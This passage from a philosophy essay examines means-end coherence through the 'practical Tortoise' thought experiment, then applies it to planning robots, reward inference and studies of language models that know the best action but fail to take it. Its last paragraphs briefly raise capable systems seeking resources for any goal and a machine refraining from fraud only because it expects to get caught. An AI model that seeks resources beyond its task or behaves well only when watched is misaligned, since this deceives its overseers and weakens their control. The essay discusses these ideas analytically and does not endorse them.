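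The account doesn't supply the missing premise either. Someone who always gave up her end at the first sign of conflict would have the disposition Worsnip describes, but might never take the means-end step.

### Judgements about reasons

In a 2008 paper, Sharon Street makes a claim about what people judge they have reason to do rather than what they intend. She holds that anyone who judges that she has reason to pursue an end thereby judges that she has reason to take the means, whatever those may be. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives an example adapted from Street. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but hasn't realised that she would have to fly. According to Street, she still has a reason to fly by her own lights.

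So if the thirsty person judges that she has conclusive reason to have a drink, she also judges, at least implicitly, that she has reason to use her coin. But she can make both judgements, leave the coin in her pocket, and still satisfy Street's claim about judgement. The claim may not even apply to her, because she need not judge that she has any reason to have the sugary drink.

The claim does rule out some incoherence. Suppose she says, with both thoughts clearly in mind, that she has conclusive reason to have a drink and no reason at all to do what she knows is necessary for it. Street would say that she has made neither judgement. Street's view resembles Finlay's claim that incoherence is impossible, but it applies only to judgements about reasons, and only when the person is aware of the conflict.

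Given Street's wider theory, this verdict has an unwelcome consequence. She is a constructivist who holds that facts about a person's reasons depend entirely on what follows from that person's own judgements. Imagine a man at lunch who judges that he ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that he ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Both are cheap and nourishing, so he seems to have some reason to choose either. But if his conflicting judgements are not genuine, they cannot give him reasons, and he appears to have no reason to choose the soup or the salad.

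Street can settle some conflicts by giving priority to the judgement that a person holds more deeply. If a woman with a nut allergy judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli with nuts in it, her judgement that she has reason to lead a long life normally overrides it. This doesn't settle the case of the soup and the salad, because the man holds neither judgement deeply. He may genuinely judge that he ought to have some lunch, but soup is not a necessary means to lunch. To derive a reason to have the soup, Street would need a principle covering sufficient means, and such principles face Broome's objection about the hungry man and the sandwich.

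The thirsty person's position is a little better, because the coin is a necessary means. If she genuinely judges that she ought to stop being thirsty, and only a drink from this machine would achieve that, Street can derive a reason for her to use the coin. If she has made no such judgement, her confusion leaves her with no reason to use it, however thirsty she is. That is hard to accept unless one is already convinced that all reasons come from people's judgements.

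## Whether something could have goals and lack means-end coherence

If having ends requires making some means-end steps, as the missing premise says, then the drink is not one of the practical Tortoise's ends, even though we have supposed all along that she wants it.

### What her behaviour could tell us

Suppose we watch her at the vending machine for an afternoon. She stands there with the coin in her pocket, as we would expect of someone who wants a drink and never takes means. But we would expect the same if she wanted a sandwich, or wanted to keep her coin, or wanted nothing. An ordinary customer rules out most of these possibilities by paying and pressing a button. This suggests an argument:

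1. We attribute ends to a creature to make sense of what it does.
2. An end that the creature can't achieve straight off makes sense only of what it does as a means to that end.
3. The practical Tortoise does nothing as a means to an end.
4. So her behaviour gives us no ground for attributing any such end to her.

The conclusion is about our evidence, so it settles what ends the practical Tortoise has only if having an attitude consists in being interpretable as having it. Daniel Dennett, for example, held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be something whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as rational. We can easily predict that the Tortoise will stay where she is, but we would predict this whatever we took her to want. So on a view like Dennett's, nothing could make it true that she has one of these ends rather than another.

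*Practical Nihilism* explains that Davidson thought we must assume agents are very largely coherent by the standards of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, in order to interpret them. This assumption looks too strong, because psychologists following Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman have found that people regularly depart from decision theory, and we still understand them. But the argument needs only a weaker assumption. A gambler who misjudges the odds still walks to the betting shop and fills in a slip, which is enough to show us what he wants.

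### Wishes, feelings and avowals

Behaviour that serves no purpose can also be evidence of what someone wants. The practical Tortoise might gaze at the machine, sigh when its light goes out, cheer up when a stranger hands her a can, and even drink from it. *Practical Nihilism* points out that people usually can't spell out the steps involved in lifting a cup to their lips, because evolution has had millions of years to perfect the mechanisms behind the movement. If the Tortoise can drink from a can in her hand as directly as she hums, we have good evidence that she wanted a drink and not a sandwich. The fourth line of the argument is therefore too strong if it covers everything we might call wanting.

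The practical Tortoise's own testimony about her ends would be harder to get. People usually say what they want in order to be understood or to get it, and they choose their words accordingly. She can't do this, nor can she answer a question to oblige the person who asked, so we can't interview her. If she says "I'd love a drink", the words must escape her involuntarily, like a groan, though they may still be sincere and we may be right to believe them.

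It is also doubtful that we would be learning about ends in this way. In 1994 Galen Strawson imagined the weather-watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care about the weather and can't act at all. One of them may hope for rain all morning and feel delighted when it comes. If such creatures are possible, something can want things without making any means-end steps, although this is wanting in a wider sense than we have given "desire". But a weather-watcher does not aim to bring about rain. Unlike the weather-watcher, the practical Tortoise could act, by inserting her coin, but she never does anything for the sake of the drink, so her longing for it is no more an aim than the weather-watcher's hope for rain.

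She comes closest to having an end if she makes decisions. Suppose she decides to have a drink. She stops weighing whether to have one, and she forms no intention that she knows conflicts with it, such as an intention to go home thirsty. Intentions normally have these effects and also lead people to take means. A philosopher who identifies an intention by everything it normally does could say that she has one that only partly works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the opposing suggestion that intending, desiring or acting partly consists in having a tendency towards instrumental rationality, which she lacks. The missing premise is therefore plausible about ends, largely because an end is something one aims to bring about. It is less secure about intentions and seems false about wishes.

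### From one lapse to total failure

Most real failures of means-end coherence fall somewhere between failing once to insert a coin and the case of the practical Tortoise. A man may intend for twenty years to see a doctor about his chest but never ring the surgery, even though he runs a haulage firm well and so can clearly take means to his ends. We may begin to suspect that he would rather not know what is wrong with him, particularly if he also changes the subject whenever his wife mentions it. In cases like his, another end often explains the behaviour better than the one the person professes, whereas no other end better explains what the practical Tortoise does.

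Some apparent lapses in means-end coherence are not failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do, but who thinks there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. He may be rational to keep pedalling and hoping. The encyclopedia suggests that he perhaps aims to arrive on time but does not intend to. If so, someone can coherently combine an aim with attitudes that would be incoherent with an intention.

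The main views about having ends disagree about when an agent is too means-end incoherent to count as having an end. The table assumes that the agent knows what she wants and what it requires, and that no other motive is holding her back.

| View | A single lapse | Failure in one area of life | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay: to desire an end is to seek it | She has stopped actively desiring that end | She actively desires nothing in that area once she has found the means | She actively desires things only while still looking for means |
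| Worsnip: incoherent attitudes carry a disposition to revise them | She lacks the intention, or something blocks the disposition | The same for each intention in that area | She has no intentions that need means, unless something always blocks the disposition |
| Korsgaard: having a will takes enough success | She has the end | She has a will, provided that she succeeds elsewhere | She has no will and so wills no ends |
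| Davidson: ends must help us to interpret her | She has the end, given how she behaves otherwise | It depends on whether another end explains her behaviour better | We have no ground for attributing ends that need means |
| Smith: means-end rationality is a further capacity | She has the end | She has the ends | She has the ends but lacks the capacity |

Smith can describe the practical Tortoise without contradiction because he separates wanting something from the capacity to combine that want with beliefs about means. He still has to say what makes her state a case of wanting. Feelings are the obvious candidate, but they would also make the weather-watcher's hope for rain a case of wanting, so having them doesn't show that the Tortoise has an aim.

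Davidson's view gives the most convincing account of the scale as a whole. Because someone pursues her other ends, we can credit her with one she neglects. So the fact that she could fail with any one of her ends does not show that she could fail with all of them. Any banknote in circulation might be a forgery, but they could not all be forgeries, because there would be no genuine notes to copy. As her failures accumulate, we have less and less reason to say that she wants one thing rather than another, but we should not expect a particular number at which she ceases to have ends.

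### Millgram's practical nihilism

Elijah Millgram questions whether ordinary people are much good at taking means. He understands practical nihilism as the view that there is no such thing as rationally working out what to do. Error theorists hold a similar view about the facts, that nothing is really valuable and there is nothing anyone really ought to do. In *A Life Hack with a Future*, Millgram makes the best case he can for his own version, which he describes as practical. It says that people are so bad at working out what to do that they do not really know what doing it right would look like.

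*Practical Nihilism* begins its case with the risk of dying in childbirth. For most of history, a girl could have reasoned that sex might kill her, that she did not want to die, and that she would therefore abstain. A boy who did not want to kill her could have reasoned the same way. Our ancestors, at least, did not draw this conclusion. In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, about 1.25 per cent of births killed the mother. In the nineteenth century, the rate outside the lying-in hospitals was 0.5 to 0.75 per cent. Allowing for the large families of earlier periods, Millgram estimates a woman's total risk at 3 to 5 per cent. Even in the early 1930s, most women of childbearing age knew of a relative, friend or neighbour who had died this way.

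This is weak evidence of a failure to reason about means. A woman who wanted love and children very much might accept a 5 per cent risk, just as mountain climbers accept risks. The argument also leaves out how little choice many women had.

The history of medicine is better evidence. Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, recorded that people gathering mandrake should trace round it three times with a sword and cut it facing west. For centuries doctors relied on treatments that did not work. The historian David Wootton explains their belief in these treatments by the placebo effect, pressure to conform, resistance to statistics and pride in skills that had taken years to learn. Millgram adds that doctors cared a great deal about curing people but too little about effectiveness to pay attention to whether their treatments worked. He thinks we are still like this. When two careful trials found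 that injecting cement into fractured bones was no better than a placebo, some spine surgeons replied that they had seen it relieve pain in patient after patient.

Readers have answered Millgram with lists of things that people plainly do well. He replies that, apart from habits of hygiene, which we owe to public-health campaigns, nobody has checked the items on these lists either. Medicine improved once people began to count its failures, and deaths are easy to count. Failures are harder to count in most other areas, but that is no reason to think we do better there. He accepts that people can do some things effectively, since evolution has equipped us for walking and drinking. But even thirst can mislead people, as when drivers stranded in the Sahara end up drinking radiator and battery fluid, which poison them and don't relieve their thirst.

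Millgram also argues that people are almost entirely incompetent at knowing when not to draw a practical conclusion that looks acceptable. A coin is a means to a drink unless the machine is empty, the coin is foreign, or something else has gone wrong, and no list of the exceptions is complete. He suggests that we should try to benefit from failure instead of trying to reason more successfully. Korsgaard thinks nihilism is not an option for people who have to act, but if Millgram is right, people have always managed to act without being much good at choosing means. But arranging one's life to benefit from failure looks like taking a means to an end. A nihilist could perhaps fall into such an arrangement, but could not consistently recommend it as rational.

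The doctors' failures also differ from the practical Tortoise's. A doctor who intended to cure a fever, believed that he could do so only if he intended to bleed the patient, and intended to bleed him was means-end coherent. *Practical Nihilism* argues against giving him credit for this. If someone thinks that seven and five make eleven but always carries the one correctly, we would not say that he has a special kind of reason for his answers, and Millgram thinks we should not say it of people with false beliefs about means either. This is fair about reasons, since the doctor may have had no good reason to bleed anyone. But a man who gets his sums wrong is still adding, and a doctor who bleeds a patient to cure him is still pursuing an end, because having an end requires taking what one believes to be the means to it, whether or not they work.

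Millgram's claim that the doctors did not care enough about effectiveness is more troubling. If a doctor would not have minded learning that bleeding did nothing, we may doubt that he was doing it to cure anyone. Millgram notes that people can organise their activity around an end for reasons other than attaining it. For example, someone may adopt a distant end because it helps her to stop procrastinating today. If medicine was often like that, doctors resembled the practical Tortoise more than they realised, at least while treating patients.

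In a note, Millgram raises a problem for his own argument, which depends on describing parts of the mind by their functions. He grants that such descriptions make sense, and are justified, only if we understand means-end reasoning and are competent at it. Saying that thirst serves to keep the body supplied with water, for example, treats thirst as a means. A nihilist who explains human incompetence in this way therefore relies on some of the competence he doubts. But only the person giving the description needs that competence, just as a botanist can say what roots are for although trees do not reason, so the problem does not show that a mind without means-end reasoning is impossible.

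### Enoch's question

In 2006 David Enoch objected to all forms of constitutivism. Even if being an agent requires having a certain aim, and a norm follows from that aim, someone could still ask why she should be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) sets out Enoch's comparison with chess. Chess players aim to checkmate their opponents, so a particular move may be correct. But if the building is about to collapse, a player should get out. The rules of chess bear on what she should do only if she has a reason to play.

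Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks the aim that agents must have. Korsgaard holds that agents aim to constitute themselves. In a passage that Ferrero (2009) quotes in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, the shmagent replies to her, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." The shmagent is happy to perform "shmactions" instead of actions, and it asks why it should do anything else.

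Ferrero replies that nobody can raise this challenge from outside agency. People can step back from chess to ask whether to play, but asking for reasons is itself an exercise of agency, even when the question is whether to be an agent. Someone who decides to escape agency for the night by taking a sleeping pill must still fetch and swallow it, so she remains committed to taking means until the pill works. Ferrero also warns that Enoch's move can be repeated indefinitely. If we judged between agency and shmagency from some wider standpoint, we could imagine a creature indifferent to that standpoint's standards too.

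Silverstein agrees that something is wrong with the question but doubts that agency is inescapable. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. He relies instead on Velleman's distinction between the question asked by an agent and the question asked by a creature outside agency. An agent can sensibly ask whether to have a general anaesthetic and use the norms of agency to answer, even if the answer is to stop being an agent for an hour. A creature outside agency cannot act for reasons, just as nobody wakes up for a reason, so it makes no sense to ask what reasons it has to become an agent.

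According to Silverstein, Enoch replied to his critics in 2011 that "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" seems to make sense as it stands, whoever asks it. Enoch also denied that proving agency inescapable would prove that it matters. His underlying doubt was about why anything constitutive of agency should have authority over us. He allowed that a constitutivist might dispel this doubt by explaining what it is for something to be a reason, without appealing to a further norm. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. That seems right, since a man who had no reason to become a father may still have reasons that he has only because he is one. But constitutivists still have to explain why a particular feature of agency gives anyone reasons.

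### A shmagent that takes no means

The objection is most effective against an ambitious constitutive aim. A creature that didn't aim to constitute itself could apparently still buy drinks and catch trains, so we can see why it might not want that aim. But if only the means-end step is constitutive, the shmagent has to be the practical Tortoise. She can't buy a drink, and she can't challenge Korsgaard in order to win an argument. Silverstein complains that a shmagent resembles an agent only as "shmess", a game with different rules and no board or pieces, resembles chess. This complaint is fair if the shmagent lacks the means-end step, but debatable if she lacks the aim of self-constitution.

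Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, applies the objection to means-end coherence itself. He imagines Martians, who have beliefs and desires but no separate intentions, and Saturnians, who are moved by single states that both represent a fact and aim at making it so. These creatures seem intelligent enough for the means-end principle to apply to them, yet constitutivists who derive it from the nature of intention can't explain why it does. But Leffler grants that taking means to ends matters to Martians and Saturnians too. His Mercurians, whose desires come and go with fashion, also take means to their ends often enough to survive. So all three satisfy the missing premise, and none is a shmagent by its standard.

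A constitutivist who retreats to this premise can no longer use Silverstein's defence. Silverstein argues that only agents can have reasons, because only they can act on the basis of reasoning, and he thinks squirrels do many things but nothing for a reason. Yet a squirrel that climbs a pole to reach a bird feeder seems to be taking a means to an end. If that is enough to make it an agent, then being an agent no longer guarantees having reasons.

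The premise also does little to answer Enoch's doubt about authority. Leffler describes a creature that follows the norm of means-end coherence except at two o'clock in the morning on Tuesdays. For the rest of the week it pursues its ends as well as anyone, so it plainly has ends. It would remain an agent without being coherent at that hour, so we cannot tell it that agency requires coherence then. Nor can we simply appeal to the value of being a coherent agent, since incoherence may sometimes be worth more. In one of Leffler's cases, a burglar will kill your family unless your attitudes are irrational. Silverstein would reply that a norm can have authority without always being worth following. But he would have to show that agency involves a norm that applies even at that hour, and the fact that agents must sometimes take the means to their ends does not show this.

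## Means-end reasoning in artificial goal-pursuing systems

Philosophers can stipulate that the practical Tortoise takes no means to her ends. Someone building a machine, however, starts with parts that take no means to anything and has to turn them into something that does. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, uses Carroll's dialogue to explain why giving the machine more beliefs would not be enough.

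### Minds and rocks

On Yudkowsky's account, Carroll's Tortoise lacks a process that adds Q to its beliefs whenever they include both P and "if P then Q". A rock lacks this process too, and carving conditionals into it, however many, would not supply it. Yudkowsky calls such a process a dynamic, as distinct from stored data. No argument can give a dynamic to something that has none, so a mind must be "created already in motion".

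He makes the same point about action, using the invented word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that there is a toddler on the train tracks, and that if there is, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It can apply modus ponens, so it concludes that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. But it will not act on this conclusion unless it also has a process that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the system controlling its movements. Believing that it is fuzzle to send such actions on would not help, because that would only be another belief about what is fuzzle.

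This is closer to the companion regress about belief than to the practical regress. The belief about the toddler specifies the action, as does the thirsty person's belief that she ought to insert her coin. A mind with the fuzzle process could still be a practical Tortoise. If it believed only that saving the toddler was fuzzle, and that pulling the toddler off the tracks would save the toddler, it would need something further to get from the end to the means.

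One reader objected that the process would need a second process to run it, and the second would need a third. A reply in another comment was that dynamics do things rather than state them. This seems right, because Carroll's regress arises only if there is an item that somebody has to act on, such as a written description of a process, and nobody has to act on the running process.

Computers complicate the distinction, because most of them keep their programs in the same memory as their data. Adding an item to memory can therefore give a computer a new process, if something in the machine will run it. Yudkowsky allows for a similar case, in which we prove to a mind that minds with the fuzzle process are more fuzzle than minds without it. The proof would change the mind's behaviour if the mind already had a process for replacing its own code with code it believed to be more fuzzle. Such a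 mind resembles the partial practical Tortoise whom D2 cures, since it gains a general ability by acting on one item. Making a rock into a silicon chip, by contrast, would not involve persuading the rock of anything.

### Where designers put means-end reasoning

Some designers of artificial agents explicitly distinguish data from process. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe a belief-desire-intention architecture, in which an agent represents its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. They wanted an agent that could find means to its ends and choose between competing options, and do both quickly enough to keep up with a changing world.

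Their diagram uses ovals for stores of information and rectangles for processes. The agent's plans are in an oval, and so is a library of recipes recording which actions achieve which effects. The means-end reasoner is a rectangle. Suppose the agent plans to read a certain book today. The means-end reasoner proposes borrowing it from the library or buying it. A filter then blocks options that conflict with the agent's other plans, unless they are important enough to trigger an override. Finally, a deliberation process weighs the remaining options and produces an intention, which joins the agent's plans.

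Bratman and colleagues require an agent's plans to be means-end coherent, which means the agent must fill them in over time with whatever steps it believes necessary. The means-end reasoner may run at any time and must run when a plan is in danger of becoming incoherent, so the agent need not want to be coherent. Bratman and colleagues say their design still needs further procedures, including one to detect that danger.

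They illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to mend a faulty screen, works out that the best way is to replace the tube, and brings a new one along. Suppose we delete Rosie's means-end reasoner and add a desire to take the means to its ends. Rosie's store of desires now has an extra entry, but nothing in the robot turns that entry into a proposal to replace the tube.

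This does not quite make Rosie a practical Tortoise, because the design also includes an opportunity analyser, which proposes new options when the robot's beliefs about its surroundings change. In one scenario, Rosie arrives to find the screen's contrast turned right down, and the analyser, not the means-end reasoner, proposes turning it up, which is a means to mending the screen.

The means-end reasoner also performs only part of the means-end step, because it only proposes means. Without the deliberation process, Rosie would list ways of mending the screen but never settle on one. In this design, several processes work together to get the robot from an end to an intended means.

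An engineer could instead add "take the means to your ends" to the list of desires and program the robot to act on that entry. But then the program that acted on the entry would be doing the means-end reasoning. The 1988 design was meant for other problems and doesn't prove this, but it shows how means-end reasoning could be an operation rather than a desire. We can see the difference in Rosie because the designers labelled the parts, but it is much harder to see from the robot's behaviour alone.

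### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what someone wants from their actions, often so that a machine can help them get it. The usual methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least tend to choose better ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we could infer without that assumption.

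An agent can be described by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

Imagine a device that always takes the first of two options. At least three descriptions fit it:

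| Planner | Reward for the first option | Reward for the second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | First |
| Minimiser: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | First |
| Fixed habit: takes the first option whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | First |

The maximiser gets what it wants, while the minimiser always gets the worse of its two options, like Finlay's imaginary being who drops her coin down a drain. The habit doesn't depend on rewards. If we changed the system's rewards to 0 and 1, so that it wanted the second option, it would still take the first.

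The same trick works for any policy. We can give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and say that the agent maximises reward. We can also reverse the signs and say that it minimises reward. Or we can say that the agent would follow this policy whatever its rewards were, so every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner.

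It also gives us a short version of the practical regress. If a planner is a fixed habit, p(R) = π for every R. Suppose we add to R a reward for taking the means to one's ends, and call the result R′. Then p(R′) = π too, so the behaviour stays the same. This is true by definition, and it assumes that adding the reward doesn't change the planner, just as the original argument assumed that acquiring D2 wouldn't make the practical Tortoise any readier to take means.

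Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the device's whole policy, so watching the device for longer would not help. Asking it what it wanted would not help either, if its answers are among the actions that the policy covers.

We cannot identify the right description by choosing the simplest one. The complexity of a description is here the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since a planner and a reward function together determine the policy, they cannot be much simpler than the policy. The three odd descriptions are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest available. And since reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost no complexity, we cannot even use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

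A sensible description of a human being would have to be longer, because it would include the details of human irrationality and account for them as biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible description is longer, and their whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. But it is hard to see why we would accept the simplest description.

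They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which we can't get from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Davidson's assumption that agents are largely coherent would be one, and it would rule out the minimiser.

Despite this result, there may still be a fact about which description is right. Two devices could behave identically even though one compares two stored numbers and the other is a lever stuck in one position, and we could tell them apart by opening them up. It might still be hard to tell the maximiser from the minimiser. If a device stores −1 and 0 and picks the option with the lower number, we could call the numbers rewards and say it seeks the worst outcome, or call them costs and say it seeks the best.

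### Language models that seem to know better

Language models learn from large amounts of text and now often work as agents. They have no parts labelled "desires" or "means-end reasoner", so researchers have compared what the models appear to know with what they do.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a gambling task. The model had fifty presses to earn as much as it could from coloured buttons with different average rewards. The researchers told the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, to use a standard method that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. Buttons never pressed get an infinite score. The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them.

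Across 64 runs, the model's calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. Even then, it mostly pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper gives this figure as 58 per cent in one place and 64 in another, and reports that the model pressed the right button only 21 per cent of the time.

In the sample response that Schmied and colleagues print, the model draws the wrong conclusion from its own figures. It gives blue a score of 1.17 and green 1.47, and notes that the untried buttons have infinite scores, but then writes that green has the highest score and presses green. So it does what it has concluded it should do, even though the reported failure sounds like that of an agent that knows the means to its end and does not take it. The researchers counted the model's reasoning as correct whenever its scores favoured the right button, whatever it went on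 to conclude. Some of the failures may therefore be more like those of Carroll's Tortoise than those of the practical Tortoise.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test with three buttons and smaller models. When its reasoning was correct, a model trained as a reading assistant acted on it 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. These rates cover only a small share of the models' turns, because the models reasoned correctly on just 16.5 and 13.7 per cent of them, respectively.

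*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, October 2026) reports a much larger test that includes more recent systems. It used 19,663 situations from settings such as simulated households and customer service. Seventeen of the eighteen systems are fast ones that choose from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. The other, OpenAI's GPT-6.1, reasons first. For each situation, the researchers asked the systems for the next action and, separately, for relevant facts, such as whether the previous action had worked.

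GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88.4 per cent of the situations. In 9.9 per cent, it got every fact right but chose the wrong action. For the six most accurate systems, between 73 and 85 per cent of all wrong actions followed correct answers about the facts. However, many of GPT-6.1's actions in this category were wrongly counted as errors. When the researchers calculated the consequences exactly, the action it chose was as good as any other in 34 per cent of these cases in one simulated environment, 64 per cent in a second and 96 per cent in a third.

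The factual questions might also have missed something the decision depended on, so Li and colleagues created 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action. JEV, a commercial system, answered almost every question about those facts correctly, and always chose the right action when it received the facts in a list. When it had to work from a record of events, it chose correctly only 79.1 per cent of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the record raised this to 96.8 per cent.

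The practical Tortoise would gain nothing from a list of her own beliefs. Unlike her, JEV could already get from facts and rules to an action, but it was poor at collecting facts scattered through a long record. GPT-6.1 chose correctly from the record 92.8 per cent of the time, and most of its errors came instead from misreading the facts.

JEV's results in a household simulation are closer to a failure to take means. Telling JEV the facts a planner would need raised its accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised its accuracy by 16.3 points. When asked to choose the sub-goal itself, JEV was right 66.8 per cent of the time. A sub-goal is a means to completing the task, so JEV often failed to find the means. But once it had the sub-goal, it could usually find an action to achieve it, which the practical Tortoise could not do.

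Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its values from the moves it made. Their "belief-action gap" is the value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best one given those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when they forced the model to move at once, and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it.

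The averages are harder to interpret than those three cases because of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. To estimate values from moves, Okcu and colleagues had to assume that the model tends to move towards positions it values more. In unfamiliar positions, the estimated values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, while a random guess among four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time. Some of the gap between the estimated values and the moves may therefore come from errors in the estimates. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

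The effect of such failures on performance is also difficult to measure. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests how well models manage a store's stock over 26 weeks, argues that we should compare a model with an ideal player who has exactly the same information. Otherwise we may conclude that the model failed to act on what it knew when it actually lacked the knowledge.

### Telling a model to try harder

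Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. Let A be a model's average score on a task, B the average score from acting at random, and C the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Then

goal-directedness = (A − B) / (C − B).

A model that acts at random scores 0 for goal-directedness, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, random towers average 15 centimetres, and a model is capable of averaging 18. If its towers average 17, it scores two thirds.

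In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from up to five and build the tallest tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. To estimate C, the researchers asked each model to find the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured every block that accurately.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them, which made its towers worse. The model partly resembles the practical Tortoise, since it neglected one means that it had identified but took others, such as stacking the blocks.

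Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", made them worse. The effects were clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its abilities allowed. These models are well over a year old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The encouragement is the closest thing in these studies to giving an agent D2. But none of these papers tests the practical regress. The argument is about an agent who takes no means to any end, whereas all these models take some means to some ends. Encouragement can help a model that already acts on what it reads, as D2 can help someone who already acts on most of her ends. If the encouragement had failed, this would not have confirmed the regress either, because the model might have ignored it for an unrelated reason. If we built a machine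 that never acted on any goal, we would know without an experiment that it would not act on a new one.

The studies do illustrate how a system can have information and fail to use it, though often the failure is only partial. They also show that added text can have very different effects depending on how a system already works. In one experiment, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning and inserted a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. This always changed the model's preference if it was less than 70 per cent likely to make the move it eventually chose, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time if it was at least 95 per cent likely to.

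Further training is a remedy that changes the model itself rather than what it reads. After Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model by rewarding it for good results, it tried 12 per cent more of the available buttons. This is more like changing how the practical Tortoise's ends and beliefs work together, which is what she needs, than like giving her another desire.

### What coherence leaves open

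We can know that a machine takes the means to its ends perfectly without knowing what its ends are. For example, Yudkowsky's process would make a mind leave the toddler on the tracks if it believed that doing so was fuzzle. Similarly, Rosie's means-end reasoner would be just as useful to a robot whose goal was to break screens.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a maximiser can work with any reward function. But if we know that a machine is a maximiser, we can learn a great deal about its goals from its behaviour. We still cannot tell whether its rewards are 1 and 0 or 2 and 1, but this makes no difference to what it prefers. Other uncertainties would disappear if we could watch it in enough different environments. So neither behaviour nor coherence alone is enough to reveal a machine's goals, but together they can reveal much about them. However, real systems are not perfectly coherent,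 and we may not know how they fall short.

A machine may also look incoherent because it has an end we have overlooked. In the customer-service situations that Li and colleagues used, the right action was often to make a change that the customer had just confirmed. When the right action was to use a tool to make such a change, GPT-6.1 replied to the customer instead in 16.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 to 7 per cent for four of the other systems. The test counts these replies as errors, and if GPT-6.1's only end was to carry out the request, it was failing to take the means. But if it also aimed to avoid changing anything by mistake, replying may have been a sensible means to that end.

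Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. They measure a model's pursuit of the goal in its instructions, but its developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once may be pursuing one of those ends efficiently. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that a model may fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, so they examine its internal activity as well as its behaviour.

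Coherence may let us predict some of a machine's intermediate ends. For example, many researchers worry that very different final goals would all give a capable system reason to acquire resources, because resources are useful for almost anything. But which means a system takes also depends on what else it wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that it is good to make money, but not by fraud. They describe this sort of restraint as partial goal-directedness, because the end does not justify every means. But the restraint need not involve means-end incoherence. A machine that wants to make money and also wants not to defraud anyone can coherently turn down a profitable fraud, and so can a machine that wants only money but expects to get caught.
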